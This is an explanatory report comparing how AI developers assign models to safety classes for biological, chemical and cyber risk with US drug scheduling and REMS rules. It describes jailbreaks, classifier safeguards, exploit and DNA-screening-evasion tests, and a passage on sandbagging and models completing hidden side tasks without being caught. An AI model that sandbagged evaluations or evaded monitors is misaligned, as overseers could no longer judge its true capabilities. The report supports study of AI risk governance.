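# Setting Deployment Restrictions Model by Model, Compared with Drug Distribution Controls

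## Why restrictions can differ between models from one developer

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released two large language models together under different safety rules. Claude Opus 4, the more capable model, came out under a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Claude Sonnet 4, which was cheaper and weaker, came out under the looser ASL-2 Standard, as every earlier Anthropic model had. Anthropic treated them differently out of concern that a capable model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, especially a biological one.

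Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained a model to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and protected its weights against opportunistic thieves. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever steals them can run it without the developer's protections.) ASL-3 kept these measures and added others. Users might notice the classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes slower checks on past conversations, payments to outside testers who found jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), and a procedure for exempting vetted organisations from some of the blocking. The company also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

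At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports results from tens of thousands of clearly harmful prompts on many subjects. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and to 98.76% with them, because the safeguards blocked every harmful answer about biology. Sonnet 4 scored 98.99% without those safeguards, a difference within the margin of error. So the less restricted model was no more likely to answer harmful requests. Anthropic was worried instead about how much Opus 4's answers might help someone who wanted to do harm.

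Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. Its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required these protections for models that reached a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. Here the threshold was roughly the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic technical education. Unless testing showed that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was far enough below, but it could not say the same of Opus 4. It called the Opus 4 protections a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept open the option of lifting them later.

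The decision drew partly on a small trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported the two Claude groups' scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet group's. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and significant extra risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but the company decided it was too close to the lower one to rule the danger out.

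Other tests were similarly mixed. On one long virology exercise, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the warning threshold of 0.80. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55, but needed a score below 0.50 to be cleared. The two models tied on 33 questions about biological weapons. Someone else could have read these results and put both models under the same standard, either the strict one or the loose one. Still, Opus 4 was clearly stronger on the longer tasks, and several outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before.

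Other developers acted on similar doubts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI switched on its stronger safeguards for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous enough to need them, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

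### Lineups

A developer's lineup is all the models it offers at one time. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* divides its lineup into four families, from most to least capable: Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Customers pay by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Opus 5.5 at half the price of Fable, Sonnet 5.5 at half the price of Opus, and Haiku 5.5 starting at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output. It also ranks Haiku as the fastest and Fable as the slowest. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Astra at five times the price of GPT-6 Sol.

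A developer's models differ in price and capability mainly because they differ in size. A larger model does more arithmetic for every token, which takes more time and money, but it can usually solve harder problems. A company that sorts a million emails a day doesn't need that ability, while a team handing over several days of engineering work may find a small model useless. Anthropic advises customers to start with its most capable generally available model, because it often needs fewer attempts and can end up cheaper per task despite a higher price per token. Many people with ordinary work therefore have good reason to use that model, and any restrictions on it affect them too.

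Anthropic's model families are all general-purpose and differ mostly in how hard a problem they can handle. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to rise with a model's other abilities, but only roughly. Anthropic (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, its small model, beat both Opus 5 and the far more expensive Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, in one part of one biology test. It did worse at using those predictions to design anything. A developer that wants to know what a model can do in a dangerous field has to test that model, and cannot infer the answer from its price.

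### Dangerous capability, uplift and safeguards

A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to serious harm if misused. Almost all such capabilities also have good uses. A model's ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank's security team and to a thief. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this dilemma in the case of an earlier Fable model. In biology, one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That skill would help a vaccine researcher, but it could also help someone growing a virus to release it.

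A model's ability to answer a dangerous question matters less if the same information is in a library. The idea of uplift accounts for this. It refers to how much a model raises a person's chance of causing serious harm above what other available tools allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any gain in human capability that comes from access to AI, good or bad. Researchers usually measure uplift as Anthropic did in its trial, by giving some people a model and others only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models got over 17% of answers right, against about 5% for novices without them. The models made no real difference on one of the tests, a long-form virology exercise.

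These tasks were done on a computer, and answering more virology questions correctly does not show that a person can grow a virus. Anthropic wrote of its own studies that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Testing this directly is legally difficult because a realistic experiment on weapons development could itself violate the treaties against such weapons. Researchers mostly use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

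A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse. The most basic kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate from the model. To build the ones for Opus 4, Anthropic first sorted possible uses into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but touched on the threats it feared. It then had AI generate example conversations for each group and trained the classifiers on them. Any classifier will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Developers can also monitor for patterns of misuse after the fact and close accounts. Finally, a developer can limit who can use a model.

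None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so developers combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate, and that users can remove many safeguards from models whose weights are public. Most of what follows therefore concerns models that run on the developer's or a partner's servers.

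### What a restriction can attach to

Tiering means giving products different restrictions according to their class, the class being the group in which a developer or regulator has placed them. The split of May 2025 was tiering by model. That is one choice among several, and it is easiest to tell them apart by asking what a given restriction attaches to:

1. Every model alike. Anthropic's usage policy forbids certain uses whichever Claude model the customer has chosen, and in early 2025 the ASL-2 Standard was a floor under the whole lineup.
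2. Each model. Opus 4 had the biological-weapons classifiers and Sonnet 4 did not.
3. Each user. A laboratory that has passed a check of its identity and purpose can ask questions that an anonymous customer cannot.
4. Each request. The same customer, using the same model, gets help with a tax return and a block on a question about enhancing a pathogen.

Anthropic argued that setting safeguards in proportion to each model's risk lets a company apply its strictest measures where the danger is greatest and restrict weaker models less. A uniform rule is simpler, but it either restricts small models for dangers they do not pose or leaves large ones underprotected. Restrictions can also be set by user or by request, but the first approach requires someone to check the users, and the second works only as well as the classifier that applies the rules.

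Real systems mix all four. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is covered by the general usage policy, and by default Anthropic also requires customers of Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, many Claude applications fall back to an older, less capable Opus model instead of refusing. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser restrictions. Anthropic also offers a sister product, Claude Mythos, to trusted organisations. It describes Mythos and Fable as two packages of the same underlying model, so the phrase "per-model restrictions" is imprecise here. The restrictions belong to a configuration, meaning one version of a model with a particular set of safeguards, and two configurations can share the same weights.

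Restrictions that set Anthropic's strongest model apart in 2025 had become standard across its lineup about seventeen months later. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by October it was treating Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help to a person with basic training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. All three, including the small, cheap Haiku 5.5, therefore carry classifiers against that kind of help. Of the three, only Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

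### The comparison with drugs

Medicine has sorted products in this way for much longer. In the United States, supermarkets sell ibuprofen off the shelf, while celecoxib, another painkiller, needs a prescription. Patients can use certain fast-acting fentanyl products for cancer pain at home only if a specially certified prescriber orders them. The rules grow stricter as the possible harm grows, partly through the legal schedules for controlled substances and partly through safety programmes that the Food and Drug Administration can require for a single drug. Ibuprofen also offers a parallel to the puzzle of Mythos and Fable, since pharmacies sell 200-milligram tablets freely but require a prescription for 800-milligram ones. The comparison has limits. AI developers can at least use a classifier to screen each request, but a pill has no built-in check on why someone takes it. A medicine also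 often harms the person who takes it, while a biological weapon would harm strangers. Still, drug regulators have had decades to learn what happens when they tighten or loosen controls on a class of drugs, while AI developers have had very little time to learn the same about models.

A developer can set each model's safeguards by that model's own measured dangerous capability, or attach more of the restriction to the whole lineup, to users or to requests. Choosing between these approaches requires evidence on harm prevented and on legitimate use lost, and the second is easier to get. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's biology safeguards so that they blocked about 85% less. The change was meant to reduce false positives, and Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and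 toxicology. A cut that large suggests that Anthropic judged much of what the earlier version blocked to be ordinary science. It doesn't show how many dangerous projects, if any, the safeguards had stopped.

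## How AI developers decide which class a model belongs to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework listing the abilities they consider dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. All three follow much the same procedure. The developer chooses the harms it wants to prevent, describes the abilities a model would need to make each harm more likely, tests the model, and decides whether the results fit the description. That last decision takes the most judgment because the descriptions concern real-world events, such as a novice building a weapon, which the tests mostly do not measure.

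### Choosing the threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most explicit conditions. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if tests can measure it, it could plausibly lead to severe harm that existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not cause, and that harm would be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The capabilities that qualify are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI instead lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the areas that need more study.

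Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets thresholds by tracing the main routes by which a model could contribute to a disaster and identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need. It groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. It also has a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for manipulating people's beliefs and behavior.

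Anthropic keeps its thresholds in two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The cyber thresholds are in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations in places such as California and the European Union. OpenAI has a similar legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses alongside its Preparedness Framework.

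If a developer does not track a danger, it cannot place a model in a strict class for that danger, however capable the model is.

### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the thresholds for the two kinds of misuse that all three companies track. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer and class | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
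|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | CB-1: gives significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining and then using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Tier 1: gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but still needs people to carry out large operations |
| Anthropic, upper | CB-2: can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon | Tier 2: carries out whole operations by itself, develops new offensive methods and adapts to stay inside a target |
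| OpenAI, High | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat with no human help | Finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
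| Google, tracked capability level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | None |
| Google, critical capability level | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

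The lower thresholds for weapons are based on roughly the same kind of user, someone without rare skills or great resources, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and Google compares it with a world without generative AI, so a model can cross either company's threshold even if a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. Google's thresholds also depend on expected harm, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. It also requires estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

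In cybersecurity, OpenAI's and Anthropic's classes do not correspond. A model that could break into reasonably well-defended companies by itself, using familiar methods, would be High at OpenAI but below Anthropic's Tier 2, which requires something new. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic published its decision to keep Claude Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 the same day, but nobody can tell from the two labels which model was more dangerous.

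None of the thresholds in the table sets a score or a rate that a model must reach. Numbers appear mainly in the thresholds for automated AI research, perhaps because speed is easier to measure than danger. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress.

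Outside reviewers have criticized this vagueness. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and among the most common gaps was the failure to state in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate. Some of the frameworks have changed since then, but the criticism still applies to the current wording for weapons and cyberattacks. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis."

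The thresholds are also still changing. Google added its tracked levels only in version 3.1, in April 2026, to catch significant risks below its critical levels. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising them, though OpenAI still applied the existing cyber threshold to Astra in September.

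### Testing the model and judging the result

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, with some exceptions for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions, it starts with a lighter check that uses factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier reasoning. Anthropic may likewise skip its most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. Skipping these tests saves a lot of work, but it also means that the class of a small model in a lineup can rest on less evidence than the class of the largest one.

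Developers often test a version of the model without refusal training, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only." If an ordinary model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered, and an attacker might still get the answer with a jailbreak. Google also tries to supply the extra software and computing time that a serious attacker might use. It reasons that other people may try harder to draw out a dangerous ability than the developer did in testing.

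Google sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, to leave a margin for surprises. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, study how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

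OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. All three companies consult outside experts, but each decides the class of its own models.

### One decision: Claude Mythos 5.1

Because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same weights, one assessment covered both. In its system card for the pair, Anthropic reports three automated tests related to known biological weapons:

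- On two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above Anthropic's warning mark of 0.80.
- On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58. The average for human experts was 0.221.
- On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies selling synthetic DNA, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic would have counted ten out of ten, by at least one method, as a "low concern" result. It plans to drop this test, because a design that passes might not work biologically.

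Anthropic concluded from this and its other evidence that the model "may" cross the CB-1 threshold. In the system card's summary, it states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but it is less sure in the detailed section. There, Anthropic reasons that it should treat Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because the model is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had treated as CB-1 out of caution.

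CB-2 was harder to decide because some results looked alarming. One task came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Participants receive measurements for one set of RNA sequences, predict the scores of others, and then design sequences that score higher. Mythos 5.1's prediction scores were above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human.

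Another exercise came even closer to what CB-2 describes. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

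This looks like a large step towards CB-2, if CB-2 means replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, mainly because of what experts reported after trying to develop attack scenarios with it. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights that only a few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4.

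The reviewers found that the model rarely proposed anything new and tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It presented guesses as real figures, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and glossed over practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who relied on the model for expertise might miss these errors, which an expert would catch.

That is a reasonable argument for staying below CB-2, though it depends more on reviewers' impressions than on scores. Anthropic also acknowledges that the reviewers worked with an earlier, helpful-only version, whose flaws may have been worse than the final model's. Although Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, it cited the model's advanced biology abilities in giving it broader biology safeguards than it gave weaker models in the same class.

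The most striking result on cyberattacks came from a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave each model crashes from Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and asked it to turn them into a working exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model had five attempts per category, or 250 in all.

| Model | Full exploits | Share of trials |
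|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |

Opus 5 got at least halfway in 87.2% of its trials, so the models differed mostly in whether they could finish an attack they had started. The test was easier than attacking a real user because it left out the sandbox that normally contains an intruder, along with other defenses. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws by the next version of the browser.

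The other cyber tests had similar results. Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 attempts on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In a test on open-source programs, where the model had to find a flaw for itself, it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5, although all three models found flaws in roughly 80% of trials. Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 known flaws.

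Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 and completing more tasks by itself, but that the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability." These four tests are poorly suited to revealing that capability. Three of them start from a flaw that someone else has already found, and none puts the model inside a defended network for a long time to see whether it adapts. Moving a model to Tier 2 would take a different kind of evidence, so a model could score 100% on the Firefox test and still belong in Tier 1.

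### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the problem of gradual gains

Ten weeks later, Anthropic released an upgrade that it described as better at coding, reasoning and vision (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but was unimpressed by how Anthropic had reached it.

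Part of the evidence came from another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about rare earths and another about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team that already had bacteriophage expertise. Anthropic again found that the model kept making errors of judgment, such as overestimating how original a small variation was.

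Mowshowitz described the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes," though he granted that this usually leads to good decisions. He asked what higher number would have put the model over the threshold. He also doubted the method would warn of a step change in advance, which he expects when someone finds a way around the models' characteristic failures.

The published results do little to settle that doubt. Anthropic relies heavily on comparing each model with the previous one, and several modest gains can together move a model past a threshold even if none looks decisive. The case for classifying a model below CB-2 also depends on weaknesses that users may learn to work around. Anthropic found that better prompting and supporting software somewhat reduced Mythos 5.1's failures, although the model still lacked new ideas. If a group found a much better way to use the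 model after Anthropic had assigned its class, the model's real capability could change without a new release to prompt more tests.

### Why test results leave the class uncertain

One reason is that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish between them. The Firefox test has little room left above 98%. Anthropic has retired another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, for this reason. It also now gives little weight to its automated tests of AI research, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. The virology exercises are not much more informative, since Opus 4, a far weaker model than Mythos 5.1, passed the warning mark on one of them in May 2025.

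If a test is saturated, a developer can decide not to move a model to a higher class even when it scores in that class's range. In an exercise on running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both objections are fair, but they leave the classification to expert opinion.

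Scores can also be too low. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused a biology task or did it badly. Test conditions affect scores too. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 two hours for the RNA task, which is less than a patient attacker would have. When Anthropic repeated the task with 24 hours, twice the token allowance and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

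More worryingly, a model might do worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding ways of testing that overcome the problem, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but this is only partly reassuring because the model was among the most capable that Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being caught.

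Finally, a high score may not translate into real uplift. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. The novices attempted five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

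In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference easily explained by chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and even that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

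That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on it, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Still, the trial found nothing close to the advantage in the computer-based study described earlier, where novices with language models got more than three times as many answers right. A developer that classed its models by laboratory trials might well have put the models of mid-2025 in a lower class than a developer that relied on written questions.

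Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic points out that short, carefully built tests may miss improvements in general ability that make all biological research more productive. A laboratory trial with novices would also miss much of this, since CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams.

### Classifying out of caution

When developers cannot rule out that a model belongs in a stricter class, they often put it there, a practice called precautionary classification. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in 2025 and with Mythos 5.1 under CB-1. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed the designation a few weeks later.

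The argument for caution is that putting a dangerous model in a loose class could lead to an attack that nobody can undo, whereas putting a harmless model in a strict class denies some customers useful answers, and the developer can loosen the restrictions later. Waiting for proof would also be risky, because the clearest proof that a model can help a novice build a weapon would come only after a novice had built one.

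Much of the burden of caution falls on people doing legitimate work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity than it had for Opus 5, and expected the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests as a result. They block less than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

A model's class is less informative when the developer assigns it without firm evidence that the model crossed the threshold, because customers cannot tell whether the developer measured a dangerous ability or only failed to rule one out. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 partly because it had treated weaker models that way, and it had not firmly established that those models crossed the threshold either. Anthropic also notes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This saves researchers time but gives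 the company less reason to find out whether an earlier classification was too strict.

A developer can more easily assign a higher class as a precaution when that class has lighter requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger safeguards before a High model is released, but for a Critical model the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. A mistaken Critical label could therefore delay a company's most important product, while a mistaken High label would only be an inconvenience. Developers face the most pressure to demand firm evidence at the top threshold, where missing a danger would also do the most damage. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos 5.1 by strengthening the biology safeguards while leaving the model below CB-2. This gives some protection if the classification was wrong, but it also means that two models both labeled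 CB-1 can have quite different restrictions.

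## How drug regulators decide which class a drug belongs to

Congress wrote the criteria for classifying drugs in the United States, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 mainly addresses abuse and sorts drugs such as heroin and fentanyl into five schedules. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 lets the FDA require a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), when a medicine's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The two systems run separately. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, has a strict REMS but is not a controlled substance, while some medicines that people abuse fall under both.

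### The findings behind each schedule

The law gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before placing a drug in a schedule, the DEA normally has to make three findings about it. The table summarizes these findings, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), with examples of drugs listed in the same statute.

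| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Third finding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, or yes with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Fentanyl, methadone |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
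| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Weak codeine mixtures |

A drug with a high potential for abuse goes in Schedule II if it has an accepted medical use and in Schedule I if it doesn't. Schedule I is therefore not simply a list of the most dangerous drugs. Fentanyl is far more potent than heroin, but it is in Schedule II because hospitals rely on it for pain and anesthesia.

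Congress defined the lower schedules by comparison with the ones above them, so regulators need a view of what belongs in Schedule III before they can place a drug in Schedule IV. Read literally, the definitions also provide no schedule for a drug with no medical use and only a modest potential for abuse, because Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse and every other schedule requires a medical use.

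To reach its findings, the DEA must consider eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence on its effects in the body
3. the general state of scientific knowledge about it
4. the history and current pattern of its abuse
5. how widespread, lasting and significant that abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how likely the drug is to cause dependence
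8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug that is already controlled, meaning a chemical one step away from it.

The statute does not weight or score these factors. Medical benefit is not one of them and counts only in the finding on accepted medical use. That finding is close to a yes-or-no question, so a drug that relieves severe pain and one that slightly eases a cough both pass.

Before deciding a drug's class, the DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS's scientific and medical conclusions bind the DEA, and if HHS recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA cannot control it.

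In an emergency, the DEA can skip most of this process. It may put an unapproved drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety." It must consider only the fourth, fifth and sixth factors, which concern actual abuse and public health. The order lapses after two years, or three if the DEA has started the normal process.

### What each schedule requires

The biggest practical difference is between Schedules II and III. For a Schedule II drug, the U.S. Code requires a written prescription except in emergencies, and pharmacists may never refill it, so a patient on long-term treatment needs a new prescription every time. For drugs in Schedules III and IV, a doctor can also prescribe orally, and the pharmacist can refill the prescription up to five times within six months. For Schedule V, the federal rule requires only that the drug be for a medical purpose.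 Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, so pharmacists cannot dispense them on prescription, and legal supply goes mainly to registered researchers.

The line between Schedules II and III also matters before a drug reaches the pharmacy. The DEA limits how much of each Schedule I and II drug manufacturers may produce each year. Companies that buy these drugs must use official order forms, which the DEA issues only to registered buyers, with the buyer's name already filled in. Buyer and seller each keep a copy for two years so inspectors can compare them. Manufacturers and distributors must also store Schedule I and II drugs under a stricter standard than drugs in the other three schedules, under regulations that the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000) amended. Record-keeping varies less, since registered companies must keep records and take inventories for drugs in all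 five schedules.

### When the FDA can require a REMS

A REMS can address almost any serious harm from a medicine, including harm from overdose or abuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA must consider six factors when it decides whether a new drug needs one:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug is likely to help
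- how long treatment will last
- how serious the known or possible side effects are, and how often the same problems occur in those patients anyway
- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, roughly meaning that its active ingredient is new to medicine.

The FDA considers the seriousness of the disease and the expected benefit because it doesn't treat safety as a property of the drug alone. RAPS's *The Limits of Risk and the Concept of the REMS* quotes the agency's definition of a safe product as one with "acceptable risks, given the magnitude of the benefit expected," for a particular group of patients and considering the other treatments available to them. A side effect that would be unacceptable in a treatment for mild rashes may be tolerable in a cancer drug.

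The lightest REMS is only a timetable for checking whether the strategy works. The FDA can add leaflets for patients, letters to doctors or special packaging. The strictest measures are the elements to assure safe use (ETASU), of which the statute lists six kinds:

1. Prescribers must have particular training or experience, or a special certificate.
2. Pharmacies and others who dispense the drug must have a special certificate.
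3. Patients can get the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
4. Patients must have proof of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result, before they get the drug.
5. Each patient must undergo monitoring.
6. Each patient must join a registry.

According to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors, about 75 REMS programmes existed in late 2014, and 39 included elements to assure safe use (ETASU).

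The FDA can impose ETASU only if the drug is effective and its risk is so serious that, without the restrictions, the FDA would refuse to approve it or would take it off the market. If the FDA first approved the drug without ETASU, it must also find that milder measures are not enough.

Congress also limited how strict these measures can be. They must be "commensurate with the specific serious risk" on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. The FDA must pay particular attention to people with life-threatening diseases, people in rural or medically underserved areas, and people with functional limitations. Where practicable, its restrictions must match those on other drugs with similar risks and fit how pharmacies already work. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publish an explanation of how it will reduce the risk.

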